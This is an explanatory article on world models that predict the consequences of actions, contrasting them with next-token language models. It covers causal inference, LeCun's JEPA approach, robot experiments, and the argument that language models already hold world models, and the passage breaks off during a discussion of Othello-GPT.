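# Can AI models that predict the consequences of actions be built and verified, and how do they differ from next-token language models?

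## What it takes to predict the consequences of an action

A world model predicts what will happen next in a system, such as a video game, a robot's workbench, a website or a hospital ward, if an agent takes a given action. The language models behind chatbots are instead trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. Researchers disagree about how far the two tasks overlap. Some, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, want agents to use a separate world model before they act (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) covers his April 2026 talk). Others think that large language models already contain a world model. Still others care most about safety and would keep the predictor separate from any system that acts.

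To follow the disagreement, a reader needs to know what each kind of training rewards and why an accurate record of past events can lead to wrong predictions about the effects of a new action.

### Two training objectives

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position in a training text it estimates

p(next token | earlier tokens)

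where the vertical bar means "given". The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so as to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Multiplying these one-step probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text, so a model that got every step right would know how likely any document is. Nothing in the formula marks one token as an action and another as its result.

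A world model estimates

p(next state | state, action)

where the state is the set of facts about a situation that matter for what happens next. Its training data are triples: a state, the action that someone took in it, and the state that followed. In most real settings nobody sees the full state. A robot has its camera images and a doctor has a chart. For such cases Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, puts the history of past observations and actions in place of the state, and the model estimates p(next observation | history, action). Training can again work by raising the probability of what really came next. The statistical machinery is the same as for text, and only the contents of the slots differ.

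A next-token model can learn to predict the consequences of actions if it is trained on an agent's log written as text, with the task followed by alternating observations and actions. As Zhu points out, the network learns a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation, when it predicts the action tokens, and a world model when it predicts the observation tokens. The order of the log matters. If each observation comes before the action that produced it, the network learns to predict the observation without knowing the action, and then to guess which action led to it.

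Ordinary text is a much messier log because writers leave out most of the circumstances and many of the actions, and rarely report what would have happened if people had chosen differently. Zhu thinks next-token training may still produce an implicit world model, because so much text describes events and their consequences, but adds that this does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

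### Planning with a world model

An agent with a world model can plan in a loop. It starts from the current state and proposes candidate action sequences, each perhaps ten steps long. For each sequence, the model predicts the state after the first action, uses that prediction as its input for the second action, and continues to the end. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. The agent scores the rollouts against its goal, picks the best sequence and carries out only its first action. Then it observes the actual result and starts again.

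Engineers call this procedure model predictive control. The agent discards nine of the ten planned steps because each prediction in a rollout depends on the ones before it, so errors accumulate. A fresh observation lets the agent plan again from what it observes instead of from a predicted state. Zhu's example of a scoring rule is the distance between the predicted final state and the desired one, measured in latent space, the network's internal numerical description of its input. The goal is in the scoring rule, not the world model, so the same model can serve different goals. An agent can also plan in advance by practising inside the model until it has a policy that needs no rollouts when it acts.

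Predicting the consequences of an action takes more than forecasting what will happen next. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) compares two ways of training a robot on recorded demonstrations. In the first, the robot copies the demonstrator's actions directly, while in the second it predicts what the scene will look like next and then infers an action to match. Yu proves that with unlimited data and perfect training, both methods produce the demonstrator's policy. Predicting the next scene may make learning easier, but it doesn't enable the robot to outperform the demonstrator. To do that, the robot has to compare the results of different actions in the same situation.

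### Origins

The psychologist Kenneth Craik described this comparison long before anyone programmed it. *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943) proposed that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, tries out alternatives on it and concludes which is best. Craik's mechanical examples fit the modern definition to different degrees. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers, forecasts tides but has no input for an action. The scale model of the liner *Queen Mary* in a test tank comes closer, because its builders could try out different plans on it. Craik also warned that any working model is an analogy and is bound to break down somewhere.

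Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, turned the idea into a learning program called Dyna. In a navigation task, Dyna simultaneously learned by trial and error, built a world model and used that model to plan routes. Sutton's 1991 paper, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, already allowed for world models that are "ofttimes incorrect".

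The term "world model" owes much of its current popularity to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which revived a design Schmidhuber had published in 1990. In one experiment, the player had to dodge fireballs in a scenario from the shooting game Doom. A first network compressed each video frame into 64 numbers. A second network predicted the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the action and a memory of what had gone before. A controller with only 1,088 parameters chose the actions, and it learned to do so using only the second network's predictions. In the real game, it then survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to count as solving the task.

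The same paper reports a failure that still worries people who build such systems. When Ha and Schmidhuber turned the model's randomness down to their lowest setting, the simulated monsters stopped firing. The controller then scored 2,086 steps out of 2,100 in the simulation but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent that moves at random.

### What people mean by "world model"

Since then, "world model" has come to mean at least three different things. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, found no universally accepted definition.

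- An action-conditioned predictor estimates p(next state | state, action). Dyna's model and the Doom model are both of this kind.
- A video generator produces realistic footage. If it has no input for actions, it can only average over whatever the people and machines in its training videos tended to do.
- An internal representation is a pattern inside a language model that tracks the situation behind the text. Zhu mentions evidence of one in Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello.

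Specialists define "world model" differently. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), another survey, excludes models that only generate plausible video, because a predicted future that looks right but does not fit the action is of little use for controlling a robot. Zhu accepts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. The disagreement is partly about words, but evidence about one kind of model is often mistaken for evidence about another. A network that represents the current position in a board game may still be wrong about the result of an unusual move. A photorealistic video of a robot arm pushing a cup does not show whether the model would have generated a different video for a push in the other direction. From here on, "world model" by itself means an action-conditioned predictor.

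### Seeing, doing and imagining

A model can take an action as input and still predict its consequences wrongly. The reason lies in a distinction drawn by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

Questions of association, or seeing, concern how one observation should change our beliefs about another. For example, customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and a shop can estimate that probability, p(y | x), from its sales data. Questions of intervention, or doing, concern the effect of changing something, such as how doubling the price would affect sales. Pearl writes this as p(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets the variable to x from outside. Past sales figures do not settle this pricing question, because conditions may have been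 different when the price was high before. Counterfactual questions, or imagining, concern how a particular case would have turned out had something been different, such as whether Kennedy would be alive had Oswald not shot him.

Information from a higher level can answer questions at lower levels, but observations alone, however many, cannot answer questions about the effects of an action. Answering those also requires an experiment or an assumption about what causes what. Pearl concluded in 2018 that deep learning, despite its successes, belongs on the level of association because it fits observed data, but this conclusion is now disputed.

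A structural causal model is a way to write the assumptions down. It has one equation for each variable, which says how the variable gets its value from its causes and from background factors outside the model. For a hospital ward it could look like this:

- severity = f
- treatment = g(severity, background factors)
- recovery = h(treatment, severity, background factors)

The second equation describes how doctors decide on treatment based on how ill a patient is. To work out the effect of do(treatment = yes), we replace that equation with "treatment = yes" and leave the other two unchanged. Park and Lee (2026) define an intervention the same way in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, as replacing one mechanism while the rest stay intact. When we only observe that a patient received treatment, the doctors' equation still applies, so we can infer something about the severity of the illness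 from the treatment.

### A worked example

Take 200 invented patient records from such a ward.

| | Mild cases recovered | Severe cases recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |
| Untreated | 64 of 80 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Mild and severe cases both did better with the treatment, but the last column makes it look harmful. Doctors gave it mostly to severe patients, who recover less often with or without it, and this lowers the treated group's average. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

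To find the effect of treating everyone, Pearl's adjustment formula takes the recovery rate at each level of severity and weights it by how common that level is in the whole population:

p(recovery | do(treatment)) = p(recovery | treatment, mild) × p(mild) + p(recovery | treatment, severe) × p(severe)

Half of the 200 patients are mild cases and half are severe. Treating all of them would give 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% recovery, and treating none would give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 55%. Treatment therefore raises recovery by 15 points, even though the treated patients in the record recovered at a rate 12 points lower than the untreated patients. Their raw rate of 58% combines the same two recovery rates, 0.9 and 0.5, with the wrong weights, 0.2 and 0.8, because only 20% of the patients the doctors chose to treat were mild cases.

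This calculation used no experiment, but it assumed that severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. Pearl notes that, for a model of this shape, the data cannot confirm or refute that assumption. If the doctors had also favoured patients with helpful families, the table would look the same and the 15-point estimate would be wrong.

The example is also easier than some cases because it includes both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. Park and Lee describe a clinic where doctors choose between two treatments strictly by age, giving treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. For one setting of the effect strength in their equations, the recorded recovery rates are 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1. But if every patient received the same treatment, 40% would recover with treatment 0 and only 30% with treatment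 1. Recording each patient's age would not help, because no younger patient ever received treatment 0, so there are no records of such patients to reweight.

Neither calculation can answer a counterfactual question, such as whether a severe patient in the table who got the treatment and did not recover would have recovered without it. Half of severe patients recover with treatment and 30% without. Those rates are consistent with a drug that rescues 20% of severe patients and harms nobody, in which case this patient would not have recovered without it. They are equally consistent with a drug that rescues 50% and harms 30%, while the other 20% don't recover either way. In that case, 30 of every 50 treated patients who fail to recover would have recovered without the drug, so the probability that this patient would have is 60%. A larger trial would only measure the same two rates more precisely,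 since nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, proves the corresponding result for world models: recorded data can determine the distribution of outcomes for each action separately, but not how the outcomes of two actions would be related in a single case. To calculate what would have happened under a different action, a structural causal model infers the background factors from what did happen, changes the action, and recomputes the outcome with those factors held fixed. The answer is only as accurate as the model's equations. An agent choosing its next action usually needs only p(outcome | do(action)), not a counterfactual. Counterfactuals are useful for assigning blame or learning from a particular accident.

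### World models fitted to recorded choices

If a world model is trained perfectly on the same 200 records without the severity column, it predicts 58% recovery with treatment and 70% without. Both figures are correct forecasts of what happens to patients under the old doctors, and a test on fresh records from the ward would confirm them. But the model is not causal, even though it takes the action as an input and fits its data exactly. An agent that plans with it withholds treatment from everybody, and 55% of patients recover when 70% could have.

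This problem is well known in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model that predicts only part of what an agent observes can be confounded by the part it leaves out, and so lead the agent to plan wrongly. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) calls the usual methods of model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" when the missing context was never recorded. Both papers offer repairs. The second uses proxy variables, which are recorded quantities that carry information about the missing context.

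Records can also mislead without any hidden cause. If the driver in a set of recordings brakes at every red light, a model can predict each next frame well while ignoring the pedals, because the red light is enough to predict that the car will stop. If the model is then used to predict what happens when the driver accelerates at a red light, it may still show the car stopping. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a world model can degrade in this way into a model of the behaviour in its data, wherever that behaviour includes little variation in actions.

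A model learns p(outcome | history, action) from records, but a planner needs p(outcome | history, do(action)). Yu lists three conditions that together make the two equal. First, the recorded outcome must be the one that would have followed if someone had set that action from outside. Second, once the history is known, no hidden factor may influence both the action and the outcome. Third, every action under consideration must have had some chance of being taken in that situation. The ward records without the severity column fail the second condition, and the red-light recordings fail the third. There are theorems about how much a learner can still recover when conditions like these do not hold.

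The surest way to meet the last two is to choose actions at random, as a drug trial does. Ha and Schmidhuber collected their data from 10,000 runs of an agent that moved at random, so no hidden factor could have influenced its actions. Their model was still not safe to plan with. The controller trained inside a model built from those runs scored 2,086 in simulation but 193 in the game.

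## The case for a separate world model that plans by simulation

Despite failures like the one in Doom, LeCun wants agents to plan inside a learned model. He objects to agents that have no such model, and to models that try to predict every pixel. He described his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) while at Meta, and left the company in late 2025 to build it at a start-up called AMI Labs.

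### The argument

LeCun points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while a self-driving system may need thousands of trials of reinforcement learning to learn that taking a bend too fast is dangerous. He attributes the difference to a model of how objects move, which people begin building as infants, mostly by watching, and already have by their first driving lesson. They can use this model to rule out a dangerous action without trying it.

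He thinks agents built on language models lack this ability. In the April 2026 lecture that Brown University reported, he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action". Such an agent can only repeat what people did in similar situations, and has little to guide it when the situation is new. This is a good argument that agents need predictions, but it does not establish that the predictions must come from a separate module. Some researchers think a language model can supply them itself.

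LeCun doubts that, partly because text leaves out so much. In his 2022 paper he wrote that much of common sense appears in no text, since people get it from contact with the physical world. In an interview for Annelies Gamble's *AI for the Real World* (Gamble is an investor in AMI Labs), he compared the amount of data a child sees with the amount used to train a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second. That makes about 10^14 bytes, roughly the size of a large language model's entire training text, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read.

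The comparison is weaker than it looks. What the eye sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes repeat earlier ones, and LeCun's own design discards much of what is in an image. Leading language models also no longer learn only from text. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) lists visual media among their training data. But LeCun's point doesn't depend on the byte count, because people rarely write down physical knowledge such as how hard to grip a paper cup.

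His other objection applies to video as much as to text. A language model can give a probability to every token because its vocabulary is finite and fairly small. A small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and no network can list a probability for every image that might come next. Most of the detail is also unpredictable. LeCun's examples include leaves in the wind and ripples on a pond. He told Gamble that he had worked on learning from video for more than 15 years and failed for the first ten because he was trying to predict pixels. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you know that it will fall but not in which direction, and a network that must predict the next frame exactly has to guess the direction.

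Modern video generators avoid part of this problem by sampling one plausible future at a time. LeCun's remaining objection is that they use capacity to predict details, such as leaves and ripples, that make no difference to the task. Ponce, a computer scientist who has published with LeCun, finds it plausible that skipping such detail is more efficient, but says in *Are World Models set to transform AI?* that nobody has clearly demonstrated it.

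### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a description of the next frame instead of the frame itself. The version for planning has two networks. An encoder turns each observation o into an embedding z, a list of numbers that serves as its position in latent space. A predictor takes the current embedding and an action a, and estimates the next embedding:

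z(t) = encoder(o(t))

ẑ(t+1) = predictor(z(t), a(t))

When the next frame arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding, z(t+1), and the loss is the distance between the prediction ẑ(t+1) and z(t+1). Training adjusts the networks to reduce this distance. If a leaf's position is unpredictable, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving the leaf out of the embedding.

That freedom creates the main difficulty with the method. The encoder produces both the input and the target, so it can bring the loss to zero by giving every image the same embedding. The predictions are then perfect, but the embeddings carry no information about the images, a failure researchers call collapse. A network that predicts pixels avoids this problem because its target is the real next frame, which it cannot change.

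There are several ways to prevent collapse. Some teams use a pretrained encoder and keep it fixed. Others compute the target with a second encoder, a slowly moving average of the first, and stop training from adjusting the target directly. This often works, though theorists do not fully understand why. More recently, *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the loss, called SIGReg, which grows as the embeddings depart from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Testing the shape of a distribution in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random lines and checks whether the points on each line follow a bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution that matches the target along every line matches it as a whole. A collapsed encoder puts all the points in one place, so they do not follow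 a bell curve on any line and the penalty is large.

An encoder can also discard unpredictable details that matter. A robot that has to catch the falling pen, for example, needs to prepare for it to fall in any direction. LeCun's 2022 design gives the predictor an extra input to represent whatever the past does not determine. For a car approaching a fork, one value of that input produces a prediction that the car turns left, and another that it turns right. The published systems described below lack this input and output a single prediction for each action. When two quite different futures are possible, a squared-error loss pushes that prediction towards their average.

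The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder converts it into an embedding. The planner draws hundreds of random action sequences and uses the predictor to simulate the outcome of each. It keeps the sequences whose final predicted embeddings are closest to the goal's, draws new candidates around them and repeats. The best sequence then goes into the usual model predictive control loop. LeCun says that JEPA systems "by construction" can do nothing except accomplish the goals people give them, according to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*. This is true of the search, which only reduces the distance between two embeddings, just as the controller in the Doom experiment did exactly what its score rewarded. But a small predicted distance is useful only if the prediction is right and the embedding includes what the user cares about.

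### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

The best-known test of the idea comes from Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the embeddings of the missing parts. These videos contain no record of actions, so the result was not yet a world model in the sense used here.

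In the second stage they froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. Each action was the change in the position, angle and grip of the robot's hand from one frame to the next. They called this action-conditioned version V-JEPA 2-AC. It learned from over 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, which fits LeCun's claim that an agent can learn most of what it needs by observation.

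The team then tested it, without further training, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that copies demonstrated actions, which they had adapted to the same collection of robot recordings. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
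| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials per figure, small differences mean little, but most of these gaps are large. The oddest result is that V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. Chance or the extra help in the longer task may explain this. For that task, the researchers supplied photographs of the object in the robot's grip, the object near its destination and the finished job. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. In the comparison for which the team reported planning times, it looked only one action ahead. It chose whichever movement seemed to bring the scene closest to the next photograph,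 and the people who took the photographs did the longer-range planning.

Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action, or about five minutes for the full 18 steps. The team ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator they had adapted to take actions. It took four minutes per action and never completed the pick-and-place task. This favours planning in latent space, although the search tested only 80 candidates per round with Cosmos, compared with 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC.

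Two further restrictions show how much the result depends on the range of situations and actions in the training data. The researchers capped each movement at about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the recordings. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, since the model has to infer from the picture which way "left" is for the robot.

### Smaller models and a theorem

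LeWorldModel, from March 2026, shows that training can be much simpler. Maes and colleagues trained the encoder and the predictor together from raw pixels, using only two loss terms, the prediction error and the SIGReg penalty. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Because it compresses each frame into 192 numbers, it can plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder.

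All of LeWorldModel's tests took place in simulation. It did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block into position and at reaching with a two-jointed arm, but slightly worse at moving a cube with a robot arm. It also did worse in the easiest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect this is because the SIGReg penalty pushes the embeddings to spread out in all 192 dimensions, while the agent's position takes very few numbers to describe.

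The researchers also tested what the model had learned about physics. When an object suddenly jumped to another place, the prediction error rose sharply. When an object changed colour, any rise was too small to be statistically significant. So the embedding seems to track an object's position more closely than its appearance, as LeCun would hope. But when the researchers converted imagined rollouts back into pictures, some finer details were missing, such as the angle of the robot's hand, which a grasp may depend on.

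There is now a partial theory of when this kind of training works. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a world whose hidden variables follow a Gaussian distribution and change according to

z' = r z + √(1 − r²) η

where r lies between 0 and 1 and η is fresh random noise. They prove that any encoder which minimises the prediction error while keeping its embeddings Gaussian must recover the true variables, up to a rotation or reflection. The reason is that distorting the variables in any nonlinear way makes successive embeddings less correlated and therefore harder to predict. The computer proof checker Lean verified the argument, taking some standard background results as given.

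The theorem covers a narrow case. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, the Gaussian is the only distribution that offers this guarantee. The equation above also has no term for actions, so it describes a world that changes without an agent acting on it. A further theorem shows that planning with the recovered variables is as good as planning with the true ones, provided that rotating the latent space leaves the cost of every state unchanged. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) calls this condition strong, and it excludes most costs that depend on a single variable, such as the height of a cup. A planner that measures the distance to an encoded goal avoids this problem, because a rotation moves the state and the goal together and preserves the distance between them. Rotation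 also makes the state harder to read from the embedding, because each number in the embedding may mix several real variables. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a training method meant to recover the variables separately.

### How far ahead these models can plan

Success in a familiar simulation may not carry over to a slightly different one. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform for measuring this, on which researchers can change a scene's colour, size, lighting, mass or friction one at a time. Planning success dropped sharply after even mild changes in appearance. LeCun, who is also an author of that paper, has since worked on a possible remedy, a model that responds to such mismatches while it is planning (NYU CDS, *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training*, 2026).

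Distant goals are also a problem. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested predictors built on five encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1. Starting from moments in expert demonstrations of simulated robot tasks, each model predicted five steps ahead, once for the expert's next actions and once for each of 100 random alternatives. The test was whether the predicted outcome of the expert's actions was the closest to a later frame of the demonstration. The models passed reliably when that frame was five to ten steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger did no better.

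The failures on distant targets came from the planner's scoring rule, not from accumulating prediction errors. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, whose predictions are perfect, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps. A planner that always tries to get closer to the goal does badly when it must first move away from it, for example to position the gripper before grasping.

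For distant goals, following an imagined plan without taking new observations succeeded in 23% of episodes. Planning again after each new observation raised the success rate to 30%, and imagining all the way to the goal raised it to 47%. Giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%.

LeCun anticipated the need for subgoals. He told Gamble that someone planning a trip to Paris does not start with muscle commands. His 2022 paper proposes a stack of JEPAs in which the upper levels predict further ahead in coarser terms, along with a "configurator" that picks the subgoals. But the first open question on his list was whether anyone could train such a stack from video, and he called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the design. In Alrasheed and colleagues' experiment, as in Meta's, the subgoals came from outside the system.

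A less ambitious use of the same models already works. Alrasheed and colleagues took a robot policy that turns images and instructions into movements, used it to generate eight candidate actions at a time, and used the world model to select among them. The success rate across 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. This is the most direct evidence among these results that a separate predictor can improve an agent whose actions are already roughly right.

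### Do errors doom long answers?

LeCun has another argument, which concerns language models alone. In talks in 2023 he asked his audience to suppose that each token has the same independent probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, and that nothing can bring it back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is right is then

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer is right 0.004% of the time. On this view, a lower error rate only lets answers run longer before they usually fail, so the architecture has to change. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) proposed "objective-driven" systems, which reason by searching for the output that minimises a cost function.

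The arithmetic is right, but neither assumption fits what models do. Errors cluster because a model makes many mistakes when it misreads a question and may make none when it understands it. Suppose 1% of all tokens are wrong, but every wrong token falls in the worst 5% of answers. Then 95% of answers contain no mistake, whatever their length. Models can also correct errors by rereading their work, running the program they have written or starting again. If a model catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance that an n-token answer is right becomes (1 − e(1 − c))^n. With e at 1% and c at 99%, a 1,000-token answer is right about 90% of the time. Long answers still fail eventually if c stays fixed, but the length at which they fail depends on how good the checking is.

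Computer-checked mathematics is the extreme case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If each line were a single token, LeCun's formula would allow only about one error in 25 million tokens for an even chance of getting all 17 million right. The proof did not depend on such accuracy, because Lean rejects invalid steps, so a mistake leads to another attempt instead of ruining the proof.

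The formula therefore fails as a general limit on language models. LeCun's wider position can still hold, because he makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he told Gamble that reasoning is more or less the manipulation of symbols. The more important difference may be that both fields have easy, reliable checks and that a failed attempt does no harm. A robot that drops a glass cannot try again with the same glass, so it would need to find the mistake before acting, and a world model is one way to do so.

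But errors accumulate in rollouts, as LeCun says they do in language models. Assran and colleagues list this among the reasons why V-JEPA 2-AC cannot plan far ahead. Replanning limits the buildup of errors, much as a programmer catches mistakes by running the code.

### What AMI Labs has shown

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that it had about a dozen staff and no product in early June. LeCun is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun runs it day to day. The company says it will work in industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare, and it has a partnership with Nabla, a health software company LeBrun co-founded. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", but he would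 not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

The main experiments in JEPA's favour were done outside AMI. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's work, though Rabbat and LeCun are both co-authors, and LeWorldModel came from researchers at Mila in Montreal, New York University, Samsung and Brown. These experiments support the ideas investors have bet on, but they do not show what AMI itself has built. They also do not test LeCun's claim about language models, because none of them compared a JEPA planner with a current language model on the same physical task. LeCun does not promise quick results. He said at Brown that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path towards human-level intelligence.

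## The case that next-token training already produces a world model

LeCun's opponents mostly agree that an agent needs to predict what its actions will do. But they doubt that it needs a separate module for this, because they think a network can't become good at continuing text without learning how the world described in the text works.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2023. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". What people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so in his view a good enough predictor would have to learn about those too.

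*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case with a transcript of a student interviewing a physics professor. The transcript includes the professor's answers but not the thinking behind them. To predict an answer, a model has to work out how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows and how that knowledge applies. A model that could do this for new questions would be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

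This argument seems sound for a near-perfect predictor, but it leaves open how close real training comes to producing one. Most tokens depend more on grammar and phrasing than on physics, and a network may learn rules of thumb that work on nearly all of its training text. Even a perfect predictor of records would share the fault of the hospital model, whose forecasts were correct only for what happened under the old doctors. Unlike the ward's records, though, text does include reports of drug trials.

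Sutskever also disputed that a model trained on human text can only match the people who wrote it. He suggested asking the network what an exceptionally insightful and capable person would do, even if no such person exists, and thought there was a good chance that it could extrapolate. Yu's proof that copying demonstrations reproduces the demonstrator doesn't rule this out, since it covers only the situations in the data. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his later remarks undermine the case for reaching artificial general intelligence by scaling language models, but a network could contain a model of the world without being generally intelligent.

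### Text as the state

A more formal argument comes from Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper from June. Dubois calls p(next state | state, action) the transition function and fits a language model into the world-model scheme as follows:

- A state s is a sequence of tokens, the text so far.
- An action a is a single token.
- The transition function adds a to the end of s, with certainty.
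- The network supplies the policy π(a | s), the probability of choosing each token.

By this definition, every language model is a world model, though a very restricted one. Its states can only be text, and its actions can only be single tokens. It has no stored state, so it recomputes the situation from the text at each step. It is trained on raw text instead of triples of state, action and next state, and its transformer architecture suits discrete tokens.

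The mathematics is correct, but the transition function only adds the chosen word to the text. Dubois acknowledges that all the content is in the policy. Suppose the text so far is "The nurse gave the patient penicillin, and an hour later". Whether the story continues with a recovery or an allergic reaction depends on the policy, so the scheme treats the network's forecast of an event as a choice of action. Zhu's account of agent logs is more useful here because it separates predicting an action from predicting an observation. A network that models text has not necessarily learned to model what the text describes, and no choice of definitions can show that it has.

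Dubois also makes the more practical claim that training objectives form a continuous range between next-token prediction and JEPA. For example, a network can learn to predict several tokens at once, or a compressed summary of the text to come. Further along the range, Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a network to predict its next internal state from its current one and the next token. If that token is an action, this is close to what a JEPA predictor does. Teoh and colleagues argue that ordinary next-token training does not inherently encourage a network to compress the past into a compact state with consistent rules for updating it.

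All of these objectives work on ordinary text. Only the last step, to JEPA, requires recordings of which action led to which observation. Dubois estimates that about 10^9 such samples exist, compared with 10^13 tokens of text. He agrees with LeCun that the goal is a model that predicts the effects of actions in latent space, and that current language models fall short of it. They disagree about whether to start again or change the training objective step by step.

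The two ends of the range are also mathematically closer than they look. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that the next-token loss has the form of a JEPA. For a text c and the token y that follows it, a typical network computes

log p(y | c) = h(c)·w(y) − log Σ exp(h(c)·w(v))

where h(c) is the embedding of the text, w(y) is a vector for the token, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The first term rewards a match between the text and what came next, as a JEPA does with successive video frames. The second prevents collapse. If every token had the same vector, they would all get the same probability and the loss would be high. But a text and its continuation share an author as well as a subject, so the paper expects the embedding to spend some of its capacity on wording and style.

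### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can look inside a network to find out whether it models what its text describes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip any opposing discs trapped between their own. They trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of the squares where players had placed discs, without the board, the disc colours or the rules.

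After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games could not explain this, because another copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes to make a prediction. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% on an untrained network, so most of the information came from training.

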